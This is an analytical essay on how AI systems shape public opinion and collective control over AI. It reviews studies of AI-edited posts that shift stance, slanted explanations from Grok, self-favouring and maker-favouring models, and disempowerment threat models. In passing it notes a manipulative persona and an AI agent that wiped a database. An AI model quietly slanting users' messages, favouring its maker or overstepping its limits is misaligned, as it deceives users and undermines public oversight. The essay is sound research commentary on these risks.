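In *AI-mediated communication*, an AI edits, summarises or explains the messages people send each other, so it can reach people who never agreed to a political debate. LinkedIn, a social network for professionals, offered a tool for improving users' posts for more than two years before withdrawing it. X has a button that users can press to have Grok, xAI's chatbot, explain someone else's post. People use these tools to get clearer prose or background information, and haven't asked for an opinion.

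*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such help changes the views that posts express. The researchers gave nine models from five families human-written texts on 13 contested topics, including abortion, gun control and nuclear energy. They told the models to turn an argument into a post or improve an existing post, while preserving the writer's voice and meaning. They scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) by its similarity to texts that people had already labelled. The main analysis excluded edits that reversed the writer's stance, because users would be unlikely to publish them.

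The remaining edits still shifted the posts. When Google's Gemma 3 improved Twitter posts, it moved them towards "in favour" on every topic except atheism, where it moved them towards "against". The other model families shifted posts in broadly similar directions, though a few combinations of model and topic showed no clear effect. More forceful language cannot explain this pattern. It would move supporters' posts towards "in favour" and opponents' posts towards "against", and these shifts should roughly cancel out because the sample balanced the two sides.

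Party politics cannot be the whole explanation either, since the topics included both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. Perhaps editing makes a post sound more positive about whatever it discusses. The models' own leanings also contributed. When the researchers asked each model directly for its opinion, the answers correlated moderately with the direction of its edits (r = 0.41). Atheism was again an exception, because the models expressed a favourable opinion of it but edited posts against it. A developer who tested only a model's stated opinions would miss this.

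Because the model families are similar, a user who switches to a competing model will often get an edit that leans the same way. Tsirtsis and colleagues suggest that the models learned from largely overlapping internet text.

Their experiment measured posts and did not ask writers whether they would accept the edits. In earlier experiments, Jakesch and colleagues (2023, *Co-writing with opinionated language models affects users' views*) and Röttger and colleagues (2026, *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*) studied people who wrote with an assistant. Tsirtsis and colleagues cite both as evidence that assistants can shift the opinions people express without the writers noticing. A writer who wants better wording may therefore publish a somewhat different opinion, which readers will take as the writer's own.

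AI explanations of posts can also favour one side, and a platform can choose which. Tsirtsis and colleagues rebuilt X's "Explain this post" feature from its published instructions and ran it on 39 posts supporting abortion rights and 39 opposing them. They ran each post five times, and Grok supplied three background claims each time, for a total of 1,170. For posts supporting abortion rights, 35 per cent of the claims supported the writer's side and 10 per cent opposed it. For posts opposing abortion rights, most claims supported the writer's side and 4 per cent opposed it. After allowing for repeated claims about the same post, Grok's claims were 24 percentage points more likely to support the writer's side when the post opposed abortion rights than when it supported them.

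The researchers removed each of the four guidelines in X's instructions to Grok in turn. One tells the model to give "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives". Without it, neither Grok's extra support for anti-abortion posts nor its extra opposition to the other posts was statistically significant. The audit used a copy of the feature and 78 old posts on one topic, so it cannot show how X's explanations lean in general. But it does show that a single sentence of instructions can set the direction of the lean, and Grok leaned the opposite way from Gemma's edits to posts about abortion.

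Tsirtsis and colleagues think European Union law would probably permit such leanings. The EU's AI Act treats systems as high-risk if their makers intend them to influence votes, which is not the purpose of a button that improves or explains posts. The Digital Services Act requires large platforms to reduce risks to public debate, but it is unclear whether a court would count a slight, truthful slant as such a risk.

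### How a small edit grows in a network

A shift of a few hundredths in one post seems harmless, but the people who read it may adjust their own views and then write posts that the AI edits in turn. Tsirtsis and colleagues studied this with an extension of the Friedkin-Johnsen model, which the sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen published in 1990. Each person i starts with an opinion xᵢ(0) between 0 and 1. At every step, they average this initial opinion with what they hear from others:

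xᵢ(t+1) = λᵢ xᵢ(0) + (1 − λᵢ) Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ yⱼ(t)

Here λᵢ is the person's *stubbornness*, the weight they keep on their initial opinion. Wᵢⱼ is the share of their attention that goes to person j, so each person's shares add up to 1. The last term, yⱼ(t), is the opinion that others perceive in j's messages. In the original model this is simply j's opinion, xⱼ(t). In the extension, an AI changes it on the way:

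y = m x + (1 − m) ν

The AI pulls every message a fraction 1 − m of the way towards its *neutral point* ν, the one opinion it would leave unchanged. Substituting the second equation into the first shows that this has the same effect as giving everybody an extra neighbour whose opinion is always ν.

The result is easiest to derive when everyone is alike, with the same initial opinion x₀ and the same stubbornness λ. Everyone then hears the same thing, and the two equations reduce to one:

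x(t+1) = λ x₀ + (1 − λ)[m x(t) + (1 − m) ν]

Opinion settles when x(t+1) equals x(t). Calling that value x and solving for it gives

x = [λ x₀ + (1 − λ)(1 − m) ν] / [λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)]

This is a weighted average of the initial opinion, with weight λ, and the AI's neutral point, with weight (1 − λ)(1 − m).

Suppose everyone starts at 0.5, stubbornness is 0.2, the neutral point is 0.7 and the AI moves each message 10 per cent of the way towards that point. One edit turns 0.5 into 0.52, a shift of 0.02. The starting opinion has a weight of 0.2 and the neutral point has a weight of 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, so the population settles at (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.08 × 0.7) / 0.28, which is about 0.557. Without the AI it would have stayed at 0.5, so the final shift is about 0.057, nearly three times the size of a single edit.

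The growth comes from repetition. After one step, people have moved to 0.516. They now write from that position, the AI pulls their messages a little higher, and the next steps bring them to about 0.528 and 0.536. Each step covers 28 per cent of the remaining distance. Subtracting x₀ from the formula for x shows how far the whole process enlarges one edit:

final shift = (1 − λ) / [λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)] × shift from one edit

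Tsirtsis and colleagues prove that the same formula holds for the average opinion of a varied population, provided that everyone is equally stubborn and has the same total influence on others. The final shift exceeds a single edit whenever m(1 − λ) is greater than λ. With the other numbers unchanged, stubbornness makes a large difference:

| Stubbornness | Final shift in opinion | Multiple of one edit |
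|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.131 | 6.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.057 | 2.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.018 | 0.9 |
| 0.8 | 0.005 | 0.2 |

People's initial opinions act as the anchor, much as the written standard did in the high-street model. They stop the drift well short of the neutral point unless stubbornness is very low. But this works only while the initial opinions stay fixed. Suppose, going beyond the published model, that a new generation starts from its parents' settled opinion of 0.557. It would settle at 0.598, and the next generation at 0.627. Each generation would see only its own small change, an effect known as a shifting baseline.

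The researchers also simulated a case in which only some users had their posts edited, using the connections among about 80,000 Twitter users and the shifts they had measured in Gemma's edits. When 60 per cent of users had their posts edited, average opinion on abortion moved in the direction of the edits by up to 8.9 times the average shift from a single round. The effect was largest when opinion was almost evenly divided and the edits favoured the smaller side.

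These simulations combined real connections and real edits with simulated people. The researchers chose how stubborn users were and assumed that those with the tool applied it to every post. They also assumed that readers took edited posts at face value, although readers who recognise AI's polished style might discount them. But the model lets edits affect only readers. If accepting an edit also changes the writer's own view, as Jakesch and colleagues' title suggests, the real shift could be larger. Experiments on human groups support the Friedkin-Johnsen model's account of how people average opinions, but nobody has yet measured the effect of AI editing across a real network.

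### Facts, policies and goals

A change of opinion about a policy may reflect a new belief rather than a new goal. If a chatbot convinces someone that a higher minimum wage would destroy jobs, they may turn against the increase while still caring about poverty as much as before. As with tactical voting, the instructions voters give the government change either way.

| Evidence | What the researchers measured | What kind of change it shows |
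|---|---|---|
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | Agreement with economic misconceptions | Beliefs about facts |
| Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues and Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues | Agreement with policy statements | Policy attitudes |
| Lin and colleagues | Ratings of candidates and support for a ballot measure | Policy attitudes and choices between candidates |
| Tsirtsis and colleagues | The stance of edited posts and explanations | Changes in messages, with effects on people only simulated |

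If chatbots persuade people more with facts than with appeals to moral values, most of the change is probably in people's beliefs about what a policy would do. In control terms, this is closer to a change in the sensor reading than in the reference value. AI editing of posts could work differently, because disputes over abortion or atheism depend less on facts, and a post edited to express more approval may contain no new information. But research on editing has not yet measured whether readers' values change.

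Actions are somewhat better evidence of people's goals than opinions are, because acting takes effort or money. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), models tried to get people in the UK to sign real petitions without revealing this aim, and the conversations did lead people to act. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found AI more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children. But most donors presumably already cared about children, and may only have learned what their money could do.

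Researchers could separate the two kinds of change by asking conditional questions. After a chatbot has argued against raising the minimum wage, they could ask its users and a control group whether they would support the increase if it eliminated no jobs, 10,000 jobs or 100,000 jobs. If both groups give the same answers, the chatbot changed what people expect the policy to do. If its users oppose the increase even when told to assume it would eliminate no jobs, while the control group supports it, the chatbot changed how much they want what the policy offers.

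## AI's influence on opinion about AI

If chatbots change people's minds about how chatbots should be regulated, the rules may change, and the controlled system will have helped to set its own reference value. One large experiment measured the first step, the change in opinion. It found that ordinary conversations with chatbots moved people's views on how chatbots should behave, broadly in the same direction as organised group discussion had earlier. Polls show that people are using AI more and still want it regulated. The companies that build the models have other ways to influence the rules, including political donations and proposals for how to measure AI, but researchers know much less about how these affect public opinion.

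### Asking a chatbot how chatbots should behave

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) randomly assigned 4,088 people in the United States to one of six chatbots and one of 12 topics. Half the topics were about chatbots, such as how human they should seem and which sources they should cite. The other half covered voting rules, energy, taxes and benefits. Participants rated several proposals on their topic from 0 to 10 before and after talking to the chatbot. Three quarters of them discussed the topic with it, and the rest, the control group, discussed travel.

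The researchers did not tell the models to persuade anyone. Their only instruction in the topic conversations was to keep the model's name and maker secret, so that participants' feelings about a brand would not affect the result. The experiment is therefore a better guide to everyday use than the UK persuasion experiments, in which models had to argue for one side. It still differs from everyday use, because the researchers suggested an opening message that asked the chatbot to help explore the participant's views, and few people use chatbots to explore their views on chatbots. But participants sent 6.6 messages on average, when two would have been enough, and 72 per cent enjoyed the conversation.

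| | Proposals about chatbots | Proposals about general politics |
|---|---|---|
| Number of proposals | 36 | 29 |
| Participants who said the conversation changed their views | 43.8% | 44.0% |
| Average size of a person's change, on a scale of 0 to 10 | 1.30 | 0.94 |
| Link with changes in earlier deliberative polls | Positive (p = 0.01) | Positive (p = 0.02) |
| Same test in the control group | No clear link (p = 0.26) | No clear link (p = 0.46) |
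| Change in the spread of opinion (standard deviation) | +0.10 | +0.11 |

The change of 1.30 points out of 10 can't be compared directly with the 9.4 points out of 100 in the UK experiments, because the UK figure is a net movement towards one side, while Hewitt and colleagues' figure is the average size of each person's change in either direction. If one participant rises by two points and another falls by two, the average change is two points, but the pair's average opinion hasn't moved. Some of the 1.30 also comes from people answering inconsistently when asked the same question twice. Inconsistency doesn't explain all of it, because views moved significantly more after a conversation on the topic than in the control group, which had a conversation about travel.

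People's views on chatbots may have moved further than their views on taxes or voting because they had thought less about chatbots, as may have happened with the Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelics. The experiment did not test this explanation, and the two sets of proposals differ in other ways.

### The comparison with deliberation

To judge whether the influence was good or bad, Hewitt and colleagues compared it with four deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. In these polls, randomly sampled citizens read and discussed balanced material and questioned competing experts. The researchers reasoned that people who disagree about which way opinion should shift can still agree that this is a fair way for it to change.

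For each proposal, they compared the average change in support after the chatbot conversations with the average change in the earlier poll. Proposals that had gained support through deliberation also tended to gain it after the chatbot conversations, both overall and within political parties. The control group showed no such pattern, but it was a third the size of the other group, so a real link would have been harder to detect. The contrast still suggests that merely using a chatbot, without discussing the topic, did not cause the change in people's views of chatbots.

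Unlike deliberation, the chatbots did not bring people's opinions closer together. The spread of opinion narrowed by 0.13 points in the original polls but widened by about 0.1 after the chatbot conversations. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points in the polls but hardly changed with the chatbots. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may be the reason, since a chatbot may agree with each user where a group of strangers would not, but their data do not confirm this. The widening may also be partly due to chance. It was clear when they compared answers before and after the conversations, but the difference from the control group was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07).

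Hewitt and colleagues take the similarity in direction as a first sign that the influence is benign. They warn against training models to match the polls, because a model could match them by worse means, or be penalised for improving on them. A positive link across 36 proposals also leaves room for exceptions, some more important than others. One proposal would let chatbots use people's past conversations without informing them. Another would let chatbots use conversational tactics to draw out users' deepest thoughts and feelings, provided the users are informed. If opinion moved in the makers' favour on these two and followed the polls on the other 34, the overall link could easily stay positive. The researchers are especially concerned about divergences that benefit a model's maker, and they recommend checking large ones individually.

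The six chatbots, each from a different company, had very similar effects. Hewitt and colleagues think this may allay fears that one company's model shifts opinion in its own direction. The similarity is less reassuring about interests that all six companies share, such as freedom to collect data, because a slant common to all the chatbots would not show up when they are compared with each other. It would show up in a proposal-by-proposal comparison with the travel group.

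Participants took the second survey right after the conversation, so the results do not show how long the changes lasted. The benchmark also comes from people who deliberated about chatbots in 2023, and a well-informed group might reach different conclusions about the chatbots of 2026.

### Who chose the questions

All 36 proposals about chatbots came from the Meta Community Forum, a deliberative poll of 393 Americans conducted by Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. Meta makes chatbots, and its Llama 4 Scout was one of the six models in the experiment. So in the half of the study about AI, the standard of good influence comes from a poll named after a company with a stake in the answers.

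This does not mean that Meta decided what participants thought. Stanford's procedure includes balanced material and experts who disagree, and the link with the polls was about as clear for the general political proposals, which came from other events. The choice of questions is the greater concern. The full list in *DeliberationBench* includes proposals on whether chatbots should be able to give offensive answers, cite local media, remember past conversations or take part in romantic relationships. A company needs answers to these questions when it designs a chatbot. None of the proposals covers whether governments should test models before release, whether a maker should pay for the harm a model does, or whether companies should build more powerful models at all.

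Bachrach and Baratz described a power to keep questions off the agenda, which works without changing anyone's mind. Meta's forum did not necessarily exercise this power, since no forum can cover every question in a weekend, but its choice of questions limits what the experiment shows. The experiment shows that chatbots can change people's preferences about chatbot design, which is a standard for models. Hewitt and colleagues' method could be used with a different list of proposals to test whether chatbots also change people's demands on AI firms or on the AI sector as a whole.

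### What models say about AI and its makers

If chatbots influence opinion about AI, the direction will depend partly on what they say about it. The best evidence on what they say concerns their makers' reputations. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, gave 21 models from seven companies 206 negative news stories about those companies. They used 25 prompts, which asked, for instance, whether a story was correct or how it reflected on the chief executive. Other language models scored how favourable each answer was, without being told which model had written it.

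Some models are more favourable than others towards every company, and some stories are more damaging than others. The analysis therefore measured *partiality*, the extra favour that a company's models show towards that company after adjusting for both differences. In an invented example, responses are scored from 0 to 1, with higher scores being more favourable. A firm's models average 0.50 on stories about other firms and 0.55 on stories about their own firm, while all other models average 0.50 and 0.45 on the same two sets of stories. The firm's models score 0.05 higher on stories about their own firm than on the other stories, and the other models score 0.05 lower, so the partiality is 0.10.

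Finke and Casper found partiality of 0.15 for xAI's models, 0.08 for DeepSeek's, 0.05 for Anthropic's and 0.04 for OpenAI's. They found none for Google's, Meta's or Alibaba's. In one answer, a DeepSeek model said that a news report did not justify regulating DeepSeek more, because the report was based on a competitor's unproven allegation. That reply is defensible, and a reader of that answer alone would have no reason to suspect a slant, which shows only when someone compares thousands of answers.

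The cause of this bias is unknown. A company might train its models to protect its reputation, either deliberately or by accident, for example by including its employees' writing in the training data. Finke and Casper also consider whether a model could develop the bias by itself. At all four companies whose models showed this bias, the newest model tested was the least biased, which could mean that the problem is shrinking or that newer models are better at recognising a test.

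Other studies find a preference for AI in general. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) asked models for advice on investments, degrees, careers and start-ups. Most of the lists of recommendations included AI, usually in first place. The models also overestimated salaries in AI. Changing only a job's title to one related to AI raised the predicted salary by about 10 per cent. Advice like this could affect people's views on regulation without mentioning it. A student who takes an AI degree on a chatbot's advice, or a saver who buys AI shares, has more to lose from strict rules. Nobody has measured whether such advice changes views on regulation enough to matter.

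A model's stated opinion of AI does not reliably predict whether it will favour AI. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) found that models rated human experts as more trustworthy than algorithms when asked directly. When the same models chose whose predictions to rely on, they favoured the algorithm even when the human had the better record. Smaller models were more prone to this. Telling a model to be fair may not reduce favouritism much. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that an instruction to be neutral and unbiased left models' favouritism towards themselves unchanged in five of six experiments and reduced it only slightly in the sixth.

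These experiments measured models' answers but not their effect on readers. Finke and Casper, for example, did not test whether reading the kinder answers improves people's opinion of the company. The persuasion experiments make such an effect plausible, but a slant this small might have little effect on someone who also reads the news.

### Growing use and a wary public

Americans are using chatbots more, but there is little sign that they view AI favourably. If AI were making the public more favourable to AI, one might expect opinion to have improved as use grew. TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey, published in June, in which 49 per cent of adults used chatbots, up from 33 per cent two years earlier. In the survey, 16 per cent expected AI to be good for society over the next 20 years, while 40 per cent expected it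 to be bad. About two thirds thought AI was advancing too quickly.

Support for regulation is high in both main parties. Cawley (2026), in *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party*, reports a poll of 1,007 likely voters by the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute:

| Measure | Democrats in favour | Republicans in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory guardrails | 82% | 77% |
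| A guaranteed off switch | 88% | 83% |
| No building of AI until it is controllable | 84% | 83% |
| Compulsory safety tests before release | 72% | 72% |

Respondents give up nothing by saying they favour an off switch, and support might fall if the question mentioned higher prices or slower medical research. Even so, these figures count against any claim that AI has already persuaded the American public to be content with it.

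Polls can't show that AI has had no influence on opinion, because that depends on what people would have thought without it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that news of layoffs and hacking would have cut the share of optimists from 25 to 10 per cent, but conversations with chatbots kept it at 16. A pollster would see a fall from 25 to 16 and might conclude that chatbots had not improved opinion of AI, even though the share of optimists was six percentage points higher than it would have been without them.

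Comparing users with non-users would not solve the problem, since the two groups differ in other ways. Most Americans who never use chatbots are 50 or older, according to TechSpot, yet people aged 18 to 29 are the age group most worried about AI. This is some evidence against the idea that using AI makes people approve of it. But young adults are also looking for their first jobs in a market that AI may be changing, which could worry them even if they like using chatbots.

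AI can also turn people against it. Cawley attributes some of the public's distrust to AI's errors, such as an AI agent wiping a company's database. If such accidents make people want stricter rules, AI has had reference influence, just as the residents of the noisy high street could grow less tolerant as the noise rose. Few people would call this a loss of control, and AI companies would prefer to avoid it.

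Because AI has heavy use but low approval, its controllers receive different signals. A firm that judges its products by usage sees success, while a legislature that reads the polls sees public alarm. Many people doubt that anyone will act on that alarm. In the Pew survey, 67 per cent had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and about six in ten lacked confidence in companies to develop it responsibly. Some of these people may give up on regulation, as Elster's fox gave up on the grapes, and the change would appear in later polls as growing acceptance of AI.

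### Political money from AI companies

AI companies can influence the rules on AI without using a model. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI executives are behind Leading the Future, a political action committee (PAC) that raises money to influence elections and supports policies friendly to the AI industry. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has been its biggest donor, and Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, is considered a force behind it.

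Such spending could change the public's goals if advertisements persuade voters that strict rules would eliminate jobs or help China. It could also leave those goals unchanged but help to elect legislators who oppose strict rules, or frighten other legislators into silence. That would interfere with the controller's action, like the pressure that weakens antitrust enforcement. Polls help to distinguish the two effects. If about 80 per cent of voters still want guardrails after an expensive campaign and Congress passes none, the money has probably affected Congress more than it has affected the public.

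The PAC's existence does not show that it has had either effect. Not everything OpenAI proposes is a defence against regulation. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI criticised the lobbying but told Fortune that OpenAI's April 2026 policy document contained good ideas, including audits and incident reporting.

### Who proposes the measure

In November 2026, Brockman also joined Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in arguing for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Under their proposal, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Brockman and Altman favour *perplexity* as a common measure, which OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026).

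Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability p to the token that comes next. The average of −ln p over the passage is the model's *loss*, and perplexity is e raised to that power. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens. At a probability of 0.6, the loss falls to 0.51 and the perplexity to 1.67. Lower perplexity means better prediction, which Pachocki regards as the main source of new abilities.

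A limit on perplexity would be a reference value and the test passage would be part of the sensor, and here a controlled firm is suggesting both. That can be useful because firms know far more about their models than any legislature does, and no one can enforce a vague public wish to keep AI under control until it is expressed as a number. But how much the limit restrains developers depends on the details. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. A limit set 0.05 below today's level would allow more than two years of progress at the old rate, but only about four months at the new one.

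OpenAI has left open most details of the limits it proposes. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman's post does not set the first limit, name anyone to check compliance, or specify what happens if a firm breaks the rules.

The published figures come from a test on OpenAI's own code, and models from different companies are hard to compare. Davidmanheim (2026) objects in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word, which lowers their perplexity per token. For example, if two models predict a sentence equally well, with a total loss of 14, a model that splits it into 20 tokens has an average loss of 0.70, while one that splits it into 28 has an average of 0.50. If the limit were a minimum average loss of 0.60, only the second model would violate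 it. Dividing the total loss by the number of letters instead would remove this particular unfairness.

A more basic objection is that perplexity describes a model only after the first stage of its training. Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which published the company's own loss figures. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool, but thinks a limit based on it would have drawbacks that a complete scheme for pacing AI would need to offset. Kaplan also notes that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving science problems. Models could therefore keep improving through that stage while staying within the limit. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates that among models whose weights are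 public, scores on a broad index of abilities rose 52 per cent as fast at a fixed perplexity as at the frontier. A limit might therefore halve the speed of progress at best, if the most advanced private models behave the same way, which Ivanov considers far from certain.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how firms divide their computing power. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators check the figures. According to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, the company has also set itself a rule to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.

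Rivalry has helped expose weaknesses in the measure, much as Hayek would have expected. A competitor and outside commentators pointed them out within two weeks of Pachocki's post. But rivals have less reason to point out what all their proposals omit. Perplexity and Anthropic's three measures all concern the pace of AI development or the oversight of AI agents. None of them tracks job losses or loss of privacy, although most people in the Pew survey expected AI to make their personal information less secure.

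These proposals are too recent to know whether they will affect what the public wants. If governments adopt one, the most likely way for it to do so is the value collapse that Nguyen described, in which people stop noticing what a simple measure leaves out. Journalists would report whether the latest model was above or below the limit, and a voter who had worried about jobs might come to judge AI policy by that measure.

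## Does collective control survive when AI shapes society's goals?

Collective control means that a public can use its institutions to set goals for a system and have the system follow them. If AI firms proposed a single published numerical limit, voters came to judge AI policy by it, and every firm kept its models within it, AI would be doing what voters asked. Voters might still not be in control, because the firms' proposal had changed what they asked for. Collective control is easier to test when split into three conditions.

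### Following, independence and revisability

A public might have to meet all three of these conditions to be in control of AI:

- *Following*: AI does what the public currently wants.
- *Independence*: what the public wants does not merely reflect what AI has led it to want.
- *Revisability*: the public can still change its goals, and AI would then follow the new ones.

Suppose a country's parents want AI tutors to teach their children for at most one hour a day. Ten years later they want five hours, and the schools comply. AI follows the parents' wishes in both years. But if the tutors spent those ten years telling families that more lessons would help, the parents may want five hours only because of the tutors, and their goal would not be independent of the AI. They could still reverse the change if the schools had kept their human teachers. Alternatively, the parents might choose five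 hours after a careful public trial, and the country might then close its teacher training colleges. The goal would then be the parents' own, but they could no longer go back. In either case, parents would tell a survey that they were getting what they wanted.

Most writing on loss of control concerns AI that stops following instructions. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control more broadly, as the ability to set attainable goals "that are not a foregone conclusion" and to achieve them reliably. The controller must also be able to reset its goals. The foregone-conclusion condition excludes cases like the sunrise, which nobody controls even though it reliably happens when people want it to. By this definition, a public that had come to want whatever AI would have done anyway would not control AI, even though it got what it wanted.

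People can use AI to form their opinions and still be independent. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real chatbot use, does not treat deferring to a chatbot as a problem in itself, but it becomes one if, for example, users end up with a distorted picture of reality or make value judgments that are not authentically their own. A patient who follows a chatbot's sound advice about diet can still be in charge of their own goals.

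To revise its goals, a society needs suitable institutions as well as people willing to change their minds. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) points out that research on democratic AI mostly seeks the public's views while developers are still building a system. It argues that legitimacy also requires a way to revoke consent once the system is in use. According to *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026), collective control also depends on who takes part, at which stage and in which decisions. For example, a yearly poll on a chatbot's tone would give the public some influence but would not let it decide whether schools should use chatbots.

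### How culture and the state could drift

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe in detail how a society could slowly lose control. They argue that the economy, culture and the state broadly serve people because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these systems need people to work, think and pay taxes. If AI takes over those roles, the systems no longer need people, and deliberate steering becomes weaker too. This could happen without any AI seeking power, because firms and governments that keep people in charge may lose out to rivals that do not.

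In their account of culture, ideas compete to spread, and until now ideas have needed people to carry them. This limited the harm an idea could do, since one that ruined its followers tended to disappear along with them. Once AI can produce, select and pass on ideas, a harmful idea can spread without human followers who are doing well. AI could also speed up cultural change, leaving people less time to learn caution, as they slowly learned to be wary of spam e-mail.

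Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of Sydney, a volatile and sometimes manipulative persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about them, and the persona became part of the training data for later models. A few lines of prompting could then produce similar behaviour in other companies' models. Kulveit and colleagues consider the harm small. The episode is evidence that a pattern can pass from AI into human culture and back into AI, but not that the pattern changed what anybody wanted.

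Their account of the state is mainly about revisability. Governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army, and soldiers and officials can refuse orders. States funded by oil revenue depend less on their citizens, who take less part in politics as a result. A government funded by taxes from AI companies and reliant on automated forces could be in a similar position. Elections might continue, but if the public changed its mind, it would have less power to make the government respond.

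Kulveit and colleagues call a system aligned to the degree that it satisfies people's preferences. In a footnote, they admit that culture "not only reflects human preferences but actively shapes them". By their definition, then, a culture that led everyone to want exactly what it offered would be perfectly aligned. They reply that researchers can still study how different cultures affect human welfare. Such research works for early death or chronic pain, which nearly every culture regards as bad. It helps less with privacy or individual freedom, because cultures disagree about how much these matter to a good life. Kulveit and colleagues note in the same footnote that many past cultures would have found the modern Western idea of freedom wrong or incomprehensible.

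In *Memetic Capture*, Sahoo (2026) treats this difficulty as the central danger. In memetic capture, AI gradually displaces the ways communities create, select, pass on and argue about ideas, until cultural change no longer mainly serves people and they cannot recognise what has happened. People notice when they lose a job or when their vote stops counting, but a change in their values just feels like wanting something else. Sahoo concludes that boycotts, public consultations and elections are not enough, since they work only if people object.

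Under this definition, people's contentment is not evidence against capture, so capture is as hard to rule out as the kind of power Lukes described. Sahoo cites social media as a precedent, saying that recommendation algorithms have already radicalised politics and shifted elections. Experiments on real feeds support a much weaker claim. X's algorithm changed some policy opinions, but several large trials found no change. Most Americans still want AI regulated, so if capture has begun, it has not yet removed their objections.

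### The argument in four premises

These accounts rely on several steps, any of which could fail. Applied to a public's goals for AI, the argument has four premises:

1. A public controls AI only if its goals have some independence from AI.
2. AI increasingly shapes how people form their goals.
3. Its influence is large, or small influences accumulate.
4. No anchor remains that is strong enough to hold the public's goals in place.

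If all four are true, the public loses control of AI even if AI does everything the public asks.

### How much independence control requires

The things people govern have always partly shaped their goals. Voters who grew up with cars decide how many roads to build, and a public health service changes what its patients expect of it. Institutions also shape goals on purpose. *Constructive Alignment* traces the idea that education should train people's desires back to Aristotle, and notes that public health programmes treat the wish to smoke as something to change. If control required goals free of such influence, no public would ever have controlled its roads, hospitals or schools.

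Control still requires the goal to be somewhat independent of the system being controlled. A thermostat whose dial always moved at once to the temperature of the room would never switch on the boiler. A slower drift, like that of the residents in the high-street model, leaves some control in place, so control weakens gradually as the goal becomes easier to move. If bad results, such as a serious accident or mass layoffs, would turn the public against AI, that is one sign that the public still has enough independence.

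AI may also change opinion faster and less visibly than earlier influences did. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) point out in *The social consequences of AI delegation* that print changed opinion over generations and left a partly visible record. Chatbots may change it within months or years, through private conversations. People can also get information about chatbots from the chatbots themselves, whereas drivers did not depend on their cars for information about road safety.

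It is less clear how far AI already shapes people's goals. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno distinguish asking AI for information from *delegation*, which means basing an important decision on its answer with little checking or thought. They accept that the studies they cite do not establish widespread delegation, since most measured only how many people use AI or would be willing to. They also cite evidence that words typical of language models have spread into podcasts. AI can evidently influence how people speak, but this does not show that people also adopt its aims.

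### When small influences matter

In the UK experiments, a conversation with a chatbot moved opinion by about nine points, and roughly 40 per cent of the change remained a month later. The effect of monthly conversations would depend on how the change fades, which cannot be determined from these figures. If 40 per cent of the accumulated change survives each month, the total after each conversation would be 9 points, then 12.6, then about 14, and it would never exceed 15. If instead 60 per cent of each shift fades in the first month and the rest is permanent, each conversation would leave 3.6 points behind, and ten would leave 36.

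A single follow-up after one month fits both assumptions. Both also depend on the tenth conversation being as persuasive as the first, which is doubtful. The results from X's algorithm suggest that effects on views level off, because long-standing users held much the same views as people who had used the algorithm for seven weeks.

Even a small shift in opinion can change a decision if the public is almost evenly divided. Suppose people rate their support for relaxing the rules on AI from 0 to 100, and the ratings follow a bell curve with an average of 49 and a standard deviation of 25. Everyone above 50 votes to relax the rules. Because 50 is 0.04 standard deviations above the average, 48.4 per cent of people vote to relax them. If the average rises to 51, that share rises to 51.6 per cent, which is a majority for relaxing the rules.

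| Change in average support | Share in favour before | Share in favour after | Does the result change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 40 to 42 | 34.5% | 37.4% | No |
| From 49 to 51 | 48.4% | 51.6% | Yes |
| From 60 to 62 | 65.5% | 68.4% | No |

About three people in every hundred cross the midpoint in each row, but the result changes only where the vote was already close.

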